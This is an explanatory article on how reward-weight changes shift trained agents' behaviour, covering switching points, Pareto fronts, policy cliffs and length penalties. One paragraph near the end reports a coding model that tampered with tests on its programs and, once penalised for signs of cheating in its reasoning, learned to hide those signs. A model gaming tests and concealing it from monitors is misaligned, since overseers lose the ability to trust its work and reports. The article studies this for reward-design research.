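# Measuring how sensitive an agent's behaviour is to its reward specification

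## Reward weights, trained policies and the question being asked

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make a sequence of decisions. A designer writes a rule that scores what the software does, and a training algorithm adjusts the software until it scores well. Most tasks involve several goals. A delivery robot, for example, should be quick, hit nobody and not run its battery flat. Designers usually score each goal separately, multiply each score by a number they choose, called a reward weight, and add up the results. Reasonable people would choose different weights. Measuring how sensitive behaviour is to the reward specification means finding out what the trained software would have done if the designer had chosen different weights, and in particular whether its behaviour shifts gradually as the weights change or switches abruptly from one pattern to another.

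### The weighted sum

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. The agent is the decision-maker and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the agent picks actions. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

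G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. An optimal policy is one whose return, averaged over the randomness in the environment, is at least as high as any other policy's. Training searches for an optimal policy but often stops short of one.

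When there are k goals, each has its own reward component rᵢ, and the agent trains on

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent must land a craft between two flags, has eight such components. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, chose it for a study of reward tuning partly because its default weights differ so much in size that equal weights do not work. The same formula is also used to train language models, where the components might be an answer's correctness, format and length. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this weighting as common practice, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also treats it as standard.

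### Only the ratios matter, at least to the optimal policy

Write Vᵢ(π) for the discounted total of component i that a policy π collects on average. The average return of π under the weighted sum is then

J(π) = w₁V₁(π) + … + wₖVₖ(π)

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies every policy's J by c. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the set of optimal policies does not change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds whatever the dynamics of the environment. Weights of 1 and 4 therefore specify the same optimal behaviour as weights of 10 and 40. A designer with k weights has only k − 1 independent choices, and an auditor can fix the sum of the weights at 1 without loss of generality.

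Ratios between reward weights mean little without units. A weight of 1 on seconds of delay is equivalent to a weight of 60 on minutes of delay, so a reader learns almost nothing from being told only that safety has four times the weight of speed.

The proof concerns optimal policies, but the overall scale of the reward weights can still affect how real agents train, for example through exploration. Murphy describes Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(R̂/τ), where R̂ is the estimated reward and τ is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. If two actions have estimated rewards of 4 and 6 and τ = 1, the agent takes the better action 88% of the time. Doubling all the weights changes the estimates to 8 and 12 and raises that figure to 98%. The optimal policy stays the same, but the agent explores much less during training.

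The overall scale of the reward weights can also matter because of a term that the designer did not think of as a reward component. Training for language models may include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (the KL penalty), with its own coefficient β. If someone multiplies all the reward weights by ten and leaves β alone, the penalty may count for only a tenth as much as before, depending on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for language models, compares several responses to the same question by subtracting the group's average total reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues show that two responses with totals of 0 and 1 get training signals of −0.7071 and 0.7071, and that totals of 0 and 2 produce the same pair. They regard this as a defect because it erases the difference between meeting one goal and meeting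 two. It also means that a tenfold rescaling has no effect under GRPO, even if it would matter under another algorithm. An auditor studying weights should vary their ratios, hold their overall size fixed and record which algorithm did the training.

### Weights are one part of what can vary

An agent's behaviour after training depends on the reward weights, the form of the reward components, the training procedure and the environment. An experimenter can easily change one of these and attribute the result to another.

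The form of a component is what it measures and how. Liu and colleagues discuss giving a reward for one goal only when the agent has already met a threshold on another, for instance rewarding a short answer only if it is correct. No choice of weights in the original sum reproduces that rule. Some other changes of form don't affect the optimal policy. If Φ is any bounded function of the state, a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same constant, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains in restating a theorem from 1999.

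The training algorithm can change the effect of a given reward weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes an experiment in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava, with the lava penalty weight set at nine values from 0 to 1. When the algorithm summed the weighted rewards and then normalised the total, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum. When it applied the same weights to signals computed separately for each reward component, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose. The agent's sensitivity to its lava weight therefore can't be stated without specifying the algorithm.

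The environment matters too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a small grid world given to expert practitioners, some reward functions encoded the task when food and water lay in adjacent corners but not when they lay in opposite ones. The discount factor is formally part of the task, but practitioners often choose it to help the algorithm, so an audit of weights should hold it constant and report it.

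The reward specification, meaning everything the designer writes down to score the agent, covers the components, their form and their weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the ways of getting it wrong into three kinds, using a city that wants short commutes and little acceleration (hard acceleration raises emissions):

- Misweighting: the reward contains the right goals in the wrong proportions. The city counts both commute time and acceleration but gives acceleration too little weight.
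- Ontological misspecification: the reward uses the wrong quantity to stand for a goal. The city rewards high average vehicle speed when it cares about commute time.
- Scope misspecification: the reward measures the right thing over too narrow a domain. The city monitors speed only on highways, and congestion moves to the local streets.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards to study how agents exploit them, using an Atari game and simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control. Four were cases of misweighting, four were ontological and one concerned scope. An audit that varied only the weights would therefore target the actual flaw in four of the nine.

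The distinction between misweighted and ontological cases partly depends on how the designer writes the reward down, though. One of the ontological cases is an epidemic-policy reward that ignores political cost. If its designer had listed political cost as a component with a weight of zero, the same reward would count as misweighted. The findings of a weight audit therefore depend on which components the designer listed. Adding a neglected component at weight zero and then raising its weight is an easy way to widen the search.

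### Retraining the agent or rescoring it

Suppose a courier firm pays its drivers a bonus for speed minus a deduction for damaged parcels, and the manager wonders whether the formula is good. She could change the deduction and watch how people drive over the next three months. Or she could use last month's delivery records to recalculate everyone's bonus under several formulas.

The three-month trial corresponds to a retraining audit, in which the auditor trains a new policy for each weight setting and compares what the policies do. Recalculating the bonuses corresponds to a fixed-policy audit, in which the auditor scores one trained policy under many weightings. Rescoring takes far less computation, but it can't show how behaviour would change, just as recalculating the bonuses doesn't change last month's driving. In the formula for J(π) above, the Vᵢ are constants for a fixed policy, so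 its score is a linear function of the weights and can never jump. Jumps in behaviour occur when a different policy becomes best, and an auditor needs more than one policy to see them.

The Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues used both approaches and shows how much their results can differ. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights while looking at 15 pairs of video clips, in each of which a domain expert had marked the better landing. After each change the software recalculated the return of every clip without training an agent, which would have taken too long for an interactive study. Once a participant was satisfied, the researchers trained agents on the final weights with five seeds (numbers that set the randomness of a training run), kept five late versions of the policy from each seed and flew each version five times, for 125 landings per reward function. Five of the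 participants had seen only the recalculated returns, and agents trained on their weights touched down on the pad 20% of the time on average. The other six had also seen a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert across all the pairs, and their agents averaged 63%. The groups are tiny and the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points each, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, the first group were satisfied with their weights on the stored clips, and agents trained on those weights mostly missed the pad, which is a reason not to accept rescoring as a substitute for retraining.

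### Sensitive is not the same as wrong

A sensitivity audit tests whether an agent's behaviour changes when the reward weights change. It does not test whether the behaviour is correct, in the sense of being what people want, because both sensitive and insensitive behaviour can be correct or incorrect.

In an invented example, a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses p points for a crash. A drive that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − p, and a car that stays parked scores 0. The crash scores higher whenever p is below 5, so a designer who tries penalties of 1, 2 and 4 will get the same wrong ordering each time. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this comparison for nine published reward functions, and seven scored the crash above staying parked. The researchers then calculated how often a car would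 have to crash before each reward function scored not driving above driving. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where that standard hardly applies. They did all this with arithmetic on imagined drives, without retraining any policies.

In the opposite case, a weighting produces exactly the behaviour its designer wanted, but a weighting 2% away produces something quite different. Nothing is wrong with the trained agent, but problems arise if someone retrains it with a slightly different weight, or if the designer's 0.30 was a guess at a value between 0.25 and 0.35.

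Establishing whether behaviour is correct takes information that the reward does not contain. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a workflow for finding policies that score alike but act differently. They state that it can flag such a pair but cannot determine whether the difference matters in deployment. To determine that, the analyst has to know what the people affected care about. A sensitivity audit has the same limit, but an auditor can run one without first deciding what the right behaviour would be.

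### How designers arrive at their weights

Designers mostly choose reward weights by trying a setting, training an agent, looking at what it does and adjusting. Sensitivity would matter less if they derived the weights from some principle. All eight of the author teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used it for their most recent reward function. These samples are small, and Mone and colleagues cite the same two papers when they call the practice "nearly universal", but nothing in this literature contradicts them.

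A designer who tunes reward weights by trial and error stops at the first setting that looks good enough, and may never train an agent with the weights just beyond it. The settings rejected along the way would be useful evidence about sensitivity, and there can be many of them. Participants in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights between 44 and 50 times on average. Papers seem to report few of these rejected settings, though the evidence for this is indirect. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely and found that only one fully described even the final problem, meaning the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. They had to write to the authors for the missing details. A paper that omits parts of its final setup is unlikely to list the settings rejected before it.

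One exception is *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026), on controlling heat-driven fluid flow. In an appendix, the researchers varied each of two smoothness weights tenfold in either direction and retrained. They also trained three seeds at the original weights to see how much results vary by chance. With one smoothness weight at 0.005, the heat-transfer measure was 1.879, within the three seeds' range of 1.834 to 2.111. The roughness of the control signal between neighbouring actuators was 0.729, a little above the seeds' range of 0.568 to 0.687. This effect is small and appears to come from a single run, but it shows up in the controller's behaviour and not in its performance.

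*ProSR* (2026), on spatial reasoning in models that handle both images and text, reports a similar check. It halved and doubled two reward weights, one at a time, and concluded that its method was reasonably stable. The average benchmark score, which stayed between 68.5 and 69.3, supports this conclusion. But halving one of the weights raised a diagnostic of the model's reasoning process, for which lower is better, about elevenfold, from 0.0017 to 0.0186, while the benchmark average fell by half a point.

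## Why behaviour can jump when a reward weight moves slightly

Training favours the policy with the highest total score. If two very different policies have almost the same total, a small change in one reward weight can change which one scores higher, and the trained agent then behaves very differently. A delivery robot with four possible policies illustrates this.

### A delivery robot with four policies

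The robot earns 1 point for each delivery and loses w points for each parcel it breaks, and the designer has to choose w. Under policy A the robot drives fast, under B it drives carefully, and under C it stays in the depot all day. Policy D is a compromise between A and B. The table gives invented daily averages for each policy and its score at several values of w.

| Policy | Deliveries | Breakages | Score | w = 0.9 | w = 1 | w = 1.1 | w = 8 |
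|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4w | 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 | −22 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 7 − w | 6.1 | 6 | 5.9 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8.2 | 2.5 | 8.2 − 2.5w | 5.95 | 5.7 | 5.45 | −11.8 |

A and B score the same when 10 − 4w = 7 − w, which gives w = 1. B and C score the same when 7 − w = 0, which gives w = 7. So A is the best policy when w is below 1, B is best between 1 and 7, and C is best above 7. The values 1 and 7 are switching points, the weights at which the best policy changes.

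The best available score changes continuously at both points. At w = 0.99 the best policy is A, with a score of 6.04, and at w = 1.01 it is B, with 5.99, but deliveries drop from 10 to 7 and breakages from 4 to 1. As w approaches 7, the best score shrinks steadily to 0 and then stays there, while deliveries drop from 7 to 0 once w passes 7. Someone who monitored only the score across training runs could easily miss that the robot had stopped leaving the depot.

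A smaller step in w does not make the jump smaller. Moving w from 0.9999 to 1.0001 reduces deliveries by three, just as moving it from 0.9 to 1.1 does, because the size of the jump depends only on how different the two tied policies are.

Policy D is never the best choice. It beats A only when w is above 1.2 and beats B only when w is below 0.8, so at every value of w at least one of them scores higher. It comes closest at w = 1, where it is 0.3 points short.

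### Any number of policies and weights

The same pattern holds with more policies and more goals. For a fixed policy π, the total score J(π) = w₁V₁(π) + … + wₖVₖ(π) is a linear function of the weights. The best available score is the maximum of all these linear functions:

J*(w) = max over π of J(π)

For two goals, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) pictures each policy's score as a straight line and J* as the upper edge of these lines. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the general result that the best score is convex and piecewise linear in the weights, and therefore continuous. The switching points are the creases where the linear pieces meet.

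This argument requires a finite number of policies. If an environment has finitely many states and actions, then for any given weighted sum, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, and there are only finitely many such policies. Ten states with four actions each already allow 4¹⁰ of them, or about a million, though most will not be optimal under any weighting.

Policy π is at least as good as policy π′ when

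w₁(V₁(π) − V₁(π′)) + … + wₖ(Vₖ(π) − Vₖ(π′)) ≥ 0

The weight settings that satisfy this inequality for every rival π′ form a convex cone. The set is a cone because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number keeps π optimal, so only the ratios between weights matter. It is convex because if π is best at two weight settings, it is also best at every setting on the straight line between them. Weight space therefore divides into cones, one for each policy that is ever best. The optimal behaviour is constant inside a cone and changes only at the boundaries. For the robot, with one weight on deliveries and another on breakages, there are three cones, in which the ratio of the breakage weight to the delivery weight is below 1, between 1 and 7, or above 7.

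Convexity could save an auditor some work, because a policy that is optimal at both ends of a range of weights is also optimal everywhere in between. The auditor can also check the training. Suppose the best policy breaks b parcels at weight w and b′ parcels at a higher weight w′, with the other weights unchanged. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight, and adding those two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(b − b′) ≥ 0, so b′ cannot exceed b. Raising a penalty therefore never makes an optimal agent do more of what it penalises. If breakages go up as w goes up, the training fell short of the optimum in at least one of the runs.

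### The compromise that no weight selects

The Pareto front is the set of achievable results in which no goal can be improved without worsening another. If A, B, C and D are the only policies, all four are on the front, because switching from any one to any other reduces either deliveries or intact parcels. No value of w selects D, even though it is on the front.

The reason is visible if we plot the four policies with breakages on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical. The lines from C to B and from B to A form the upper boundary of the points, and D lies just below it. At 2.5 breakages, the line from B to A is at 8.5 deliveries, while D makes 8.2. Choosing a weight sets the slope of another straight line, and the best policy for that weight is the first point this line touches when lowered from above. Whatever the slope, it first touches A, B or C. In this literature, the policies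 that some weighted sum can select are called the convex hull. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) uses the term convex coverage set for a subset of the hull that includes a best policy for every weighting.

An auditor with such a set could find every switching point by rescoring its members, without further training. But computing the set for a large problem takes many training runs.

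A weighted sum can miss a compromise that matters in practice. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site, perhaps because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site has less of each mineral than the site that specialises in it, it can fall below the straight line between the other two sites on a plot of the two mineral yields. Then no pair of prices gives the mixed site the highest weighted sum.

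This changes somewhat if the agent can randomise. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B averages 8.5 deliveries and 2.5 breakages, which beats D outright. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) show that when agents are judged on long-run averages in a finite environment, the achievable results fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a policy that does not randomise, and the edges between corners are mixtures. The polytope has no dents in which a compromise like D could be Pareto-optimal but missed by every weighted sum. The claim that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front therefore applies to agents that cannot randomise.

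Randomising does not give the designer finer control through w, though. At w = 1 exactly, A, B and every mixture of them score 6, so the weighted sum does not determine which one the robot chooses. B and C tie in the same way at w = 7, and at every other value a single corner scores highest. A designer who wants about 2.5 breakages a day gets 4 with w slightly below 1 and 1 with w slightly above it. The designer can solve this by changing the form of the reward specification, for instance by maximising deliveries subject to a cap of 2.5 breakages. That rule selects D from the four original policies, or the even mixture of A and B if the robot may randomise.

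Luo and Pappas also show that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. Even so, a change in one state can greatly affect the outcome. B and C might differ only in whether the robot leaves the depot in the morning or stays there, and that choice makes a difference of seven deliveries.

### When behaviour changes gradually instead

Suppose the robot can make any number of deliveries x up to 10 and breaks x²/20 parcels a day, because hurrying makes each delivery riskier. Its score is x − wx²/20, which is highest at x = 10/w once w is above 1. The best number of deliveries now falls gradually as w rises, with no switching point. Raising w from 1 to 1.05 cuts deliveries from 10 to about 9.5, and doubling w to 2 halves them.

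Whether the best policy changes gradually or jumps as the weights change depends on the shape of the Pareto front. Where the front curves outwards, the best policy moves gradually along it. The best policy jumps across any straight stretch or dent, and at a sharp corner, such as B, it stays the same over a range of weights. Having a continuum of policies is therefore not enough for gradual change. The mixtures of A and B form a continuum, but the best policy still jumps from one end of it to the other.

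Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair (2024), in *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization*, prove that behaviour changes gradually with the weights in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control engineering model in which a system responds linearly to its controls and the designer penalises errors and effort quadratically. One of their examples is keeping a pendulum upright without accelerating too much. If the weights change by a small amount ε, every objective changes by at most a constant times ε. The constant grows as the controlled system gets closer to instability, and its formula contains one quantity raised to the 29th power. They say the bound is unlikely to be tight, so although it rules out jumps, it is little help in predicting how fast a particular controller will change. They also warn that in multi-objective problems generally, nearby weights can lead to distant points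 on the Pareto front.

Many realistic tasks probably combine the two patterns. A robot might adjust its speed gradually over a range of weights and then abruptly change its route. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes the link between reward functions and optimal policies as continuous except for occasional breaks. The paper makes this observation to motivate its method and does not measure how frequent the breaks are.

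### The Policy Cliff

The robot example treats a whole policy as one choice. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses how any small change in the reward, including a change in a weight, affects an agent's individual decisions.

It starts with action values. Write Q(s, a) for the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions with optimal action values Q₁ and Q₂, and let ‖·‖ stand for the largest absolute difference over all states and actions. Then

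‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ ≤ ‖R₁ − R₂‖ / (1 − γ)

If the reward changes by at most δ at each step, the return changes by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99. So if a designer changes the weight on a component by 0.01, and the component's size never exceeds 1 per step, no action value can change by more than 1. The change reaches 1 only if the component is at its maximum at every step.

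Xu then moves from action values to the set of best actions in each state, using a classical result about maxima. A small enough change in the reward cannot add a clearly inferior action to this set, but it can remove an action that was tied for best. In the robot example, the action values change smoothly as w moves away from 1, but the set shrinks abruptly from {A, B} to {A} just below 1 or {B} just above.

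How the optimal policy responds to a small change in reward depends on whether any actions tie for best. If every state has a single best action, and still has one under all nearby rewards, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward. When the set of actions is finite, this means that a small enough change in reward leaves the policy unchanged, because there are no intermediate actions.

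If two actions tie for best, the optimal policy is discontinuous at that point. Xu's constructive proof starts from a state in which actions a₁ and a₂ are tied and the policy picks a₁. It raises the action value of a₂ by a tiny amount ε, then works backwards to find a reward function that would produce the new action values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, and under it a₂ is the only best action in that state, however small ε is. The policy still jumps if the agent divides its choices evenly among tied actions. If m actions tie and one becomes slightly better than the rest, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to it, which is half when two actions tie and 90% when ten do.

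This proof lets the reward change in whatever way is needed to break the tie. But adjusting a weight can break a tie, and so cause a jump, only if the tied actions differ in the quantity the weight multiplies. Suppose two streets lead to the same customer, and the robot delivers and breaks as much on either. The streets then tie at every value of the breakage weight w, so adjusting w cannot make the robot prefer one. Its choice of street may still differ between training runs, but the weight does not cause this.

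A small change in a reward weight can switch the best action when two actions are nearly tied, much as it can when they are exactly tied. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the action gap in a state as the difference in value between the best action and its closest competitor, and shows that a small disturbance can change the action only where this gap is small. If no action value moves by more than δ, the gap between two actions shrinks by at most 2δ, so an action that leads by more than 2δ remains the best. An auditor can use this bound to derive a safety margin around a weight setting.

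### Smoothing the jump with randomness

Xu proves that entropy regularisation removes the discontinuity. The designer adds a bonus to the reward equal to a temperature τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The optimal policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). Boltzmann exploration uses the same formula just to explore, but here the randomness is part of the objective the agent is trained on.

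If the rewards change from R₁ to R₂, the probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

‖R₁ − R₂‖ / (2τ(1 − γ))

Small reward changes therefore have small effects, provided τ is not too small.

To see this with the robot, suppose it chooses only between A and B, once each morning. B leads A by (7 − w) − (10 − 4w) = 3(w − 1) points, so the chance of B is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(w − 1)/τ))

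At τ = 0.1, moving w from 0.95 to 1.05 raises the chance of B from 18% to 82%. At τ = 1, the same move raises it only from 46% to 54%.

Both curves are continuous, but the one for τ = 0.1 would look like a jump to anyone testing widely spaced weights. The chance of B rises from 10% to 90% as w goes from about 0.93 to 1.07 at τ = 0.1, and from about 0.27 to 1.73 at τ = 1. The width of the transition is proportional to the temperature. Xu's bound is uninformative at the lower temperature because it exceeds 1, the most a probability can change. Changing w by 0.1 changes A's score by 0.4, which gives a bound of 2 (with γ = 0, since there is only one decision). With γ = 0.99, the bound would be a hundred times larger.

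Higher temperatures have a cost, which Xu acknowledges. At w = 1.5 policy B is better than A by 1.5 points, but at τ = 1 the robot still chooses A on 18% of mornings and loses about 0.27 points a day on average. Nor does the randomness produce a moderate robot. On any given day it drives either fast or carefully, and only its average over many days looks like a compromise. (If the bonus applied to each small decision along the way, the robot might mix the two styles within a day.)

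Other sources of randomness can blur a switch. Some planning software draws a random batch of candidate actions, evaluates them and takes the best. Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators*, analyse this procedure when the possible actions form a continuum. Close to a tie, the agent's choice depends partly on which candidates were drawn, and the probability of each choice changes continuously across what they call a switching layer, which gets thinner as the batch gets larger.

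The KL penalty is the usual stabiliser for language models. Xu argues that it breaks ties among equally rewarded policies by favouring the one closest to the reference model.

### Does the argument apply to trained agents?

One objection is that exact ties are rare. Dai and Zhang note that a generic disturbance breaks them, though symmetry in a problem can produce them systematically. This is some comfort to a designer who asks about only one exact weight setting, because that setting is unlikely to fall exactly on a switching point.

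Exact ties are rare, but that is no evidence that a range of weights is free of jumps. Designers usually know the right weight only to within a range. If the right penalty for a broken parcel could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, the range includes the tie at w = 1, even if nobody chooses that value. Cones with different optimal policies meet at walls where those policies tie, so a path from one cone to another must cross a wall.

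Ties are also not rare under pass/fail rewards. Xu points out that if a language model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, every correct solution earns the same reward however it is written, so many next words tie for the highest value. Suppose the designer adds a reward for British spelling with weight v. At v = 0 the spelling is arbitrary, but at v = 0.001 the optimal policy gets every answer right in British spelling. Zero is a switching point here, so an auditor who gradually raises a neglected component's weight from zero should look for the largest change at the first step.

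A more serious objection is that these theorems all describe optimal policies, while training produces approximate ones. At w = 1.05, policy B scores 5.95 and A scores 5.8, a difference of 2.5%, so an algorithm that reliably gets within 5% of the best score could settle on either. At w = 1 it could even settle on D, whose score of 5.7 is exactly 95% of the best, although no weight makes D optimal. Close to a switching point, the random seed can therefore matter as much as the weight. A single run on each side of that point might show a jump that was due to luck, or miss one that a better algorithm would have revealed. Xu similarly argues that the constant noise of training can push an agent back and forth among policies with similar scores, which may account for some of the variation between runs.

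Xu's theorems establish that jumps are possible and where to look for them, but not how often trained agents jump. Xu reports some training experiments with altered rewards, but concedes that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation. The published cases that Xu reinterprets as policy jumps do not provide that validation either. In one, a coding model had learned to cheat by tampering with the tests on its programs. When its developers began to penalise signs of cheating in its written reasoning, it learned to cheat without showing those signs. Its strategy certainly changed, but Xu admits that nobody knows how large the change in reward was, and a large change in reward would be expected to change behaviour a lot.

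### Jumps that designers want

Designers sometimes rely on such a jump. If a model's answers are equally correct in free text and in a structured format, a small bonus for the structured format should make the optimal policy switch to it completely. Xu calls this the tie-breaker effect and proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can cause this switch.

Length penalties are the main practical example. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often write far more than they need to. If a short and a long solution are both correct, a slight length penalty should favour the short one without reducing accuracy.

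Whether a penalty only breaks ties depends on its total size, which can be hard to judge from the weight. Xu cites a method that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of a word) by which the response misses a requested length. A response that misses by 3,400 tokens loses 1.02 points, more than it earned by being correct. For models whose responses run to thousands of tokens, the penalty therefore creates a trade-off between meeting the requested length and being accurate.

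The tie may not exist either. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several length-control methods on three models. In many combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rises with length up to a peak and then levels off or declines. In these cases, shortening the reasoning causes more wrong answers if its length is below the peak, but doesn't reduce accuracy, and may improve it, while the length stays above the peak.

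Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise length only in correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 − αf, where f rises from 0 to 1 with the length of the response and α is below 1, so even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one. They prove that, for an idealised model able to produce any response, the optimal policy is still always right. Their formula also implies that this policy gives the shortest correct answer for every positive α, so the theory predicts a single jump as α rises above zero and no further change between 0.05 and 0.4.

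When Arora and Zanette trained models with α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, however, responses became progressively shorter as α rose. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, setting α to 0.1 cut their larger model's responses from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. Accuracy fell further at α = 0.4, which they attribute to the model shortening its responses too quickly to adapt. Training lasted only 100 steps, so the models probably stopped far from the optimum, and α determined how hard training pushed them towards shorter answers. With much longer training, the four settings might have produced more similar results.

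Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, made the change in behaviour abrupt again. When all the sampled responses to a question are correct, their rewards differ only through the length penalty, so the standard deviation is proportional to α and the division cancels α out. Arora and Zanette calculate that, if the rewards are evenly spread, the shortest response gets a training signal of √3 whatever the value of α. When they trained with this normalisation, response length collapsed and accuracy dropped sharply. The same explanation fits the lava experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where a tiny penalty weight had almost its full effect once the algorithm normalised the summed reward.

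## What to measure as a change in behaviour

When the breakage weight in the delivery-robot example passes 7, the robot's best score changes continuously but its deliveries drop from 7 to 0, so whether the change looks abrupt depends on what is measured. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) state in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* that the optimal policy can vary sharply with the weights, and that how sharply depends on how much the goals conflict. Checking this on a trained agent requires first choosing a behaviour measure, the quantity or category that an audit records about what a policy does.

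A badly chosen measure can make a gradual change in behaviour look like a jump. In the version of the robot example where the best number of deliveries is 10/w, the robot slows down gradually as w rises above 1. If the auditor records only whether it makes at least 8 deliveries a day, the result changes from yes to no as soon as w exceeds 1.25. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect in tests of language models, where a score that improves steadily with model size appears to jump when testers convert it to pass or fail. Researchers disagree about how many of the reported jumps in language models' abilities arise this way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo blamed discontinuous metrics, and that Du and colleagues replied that the jump remains on some tasks even with continuous ones. An auditor can avoid the problem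 by recording the underlying number alongside any pass/fail result.

### Returns, events and visits

The easiest measure to obtain is the separate return for each goal, Vᵢ in the earlier formulas, because the training software usually computes it already. It reveals more than the total score, which barely changes at the switch at w = 7. But these returns don't capture differences that the designer did not score. If one route passes a school and another does not, and the robot delivers and breaks the same amount on both, the two policies have identical returns.

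Rates of named events are easier to interpret, and they can show differences that an overall score hides. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies when an assistant that follows a group conversation should speak up. It reports how often the assistant spoke when it should have stayed silent, and how often it stayed silent when it should have spoken. Without extra training or written reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had similar overall scores, 0.462 and 0.436, on a measure that gives equal weight to moments for speaking and moments for silence. But GPT-4o missed every opportunity to help and interrupted at 6.5% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, while GPT-5.1 missed 31% of the opportunities and interrupted at 47% of those moments.

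Event rates only cover events that somebody thought of beforehand. Rare events also take many trials to detect. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 trips, an auditor who watches 50 trips has a 95% chance of seeing no crash.

A more complete measure is how often a policy visits each state and what it does there. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) defines the occupancy measure of a policy π as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

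The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the share of its time, with later steps discounted by a factor γ, that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The policy's return on any reward component r(s, a) is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return on every such component, including ones nobody thought to list. In principle, the occupancy measure captures everything about a policy except what it would do in states it never reaches.

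Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so an auditor counting visits to states needs a way to treat similar states as similar. One common tool is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, where effort is the amount moved times how far it moves. The result depends on how the auditor measures distance between states, and *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) learns that distance from data. Rare but serious events have little effect on the result, since a crash that occupies one step in 10,000 barely changes the distribution.

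Another option is to show two policies the same observations and compare their actions. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the difference between their action distributions over a chosen distribution of observations, and proves that the average is zero when the policies agree on almost all of them. Disagreements on observations outside that distribution don't affect the average, and a disagreement on a single decisive observation barely changes it. If the careful robot and the parked one differ only in whether they leave the depot in the morning, and that decision depends on one of 1,000 equally weighted observations, their policies agree on 99.9% of the observations even though the robots spend the day very differently.

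### Embeddings, and policies that score alike but act differently

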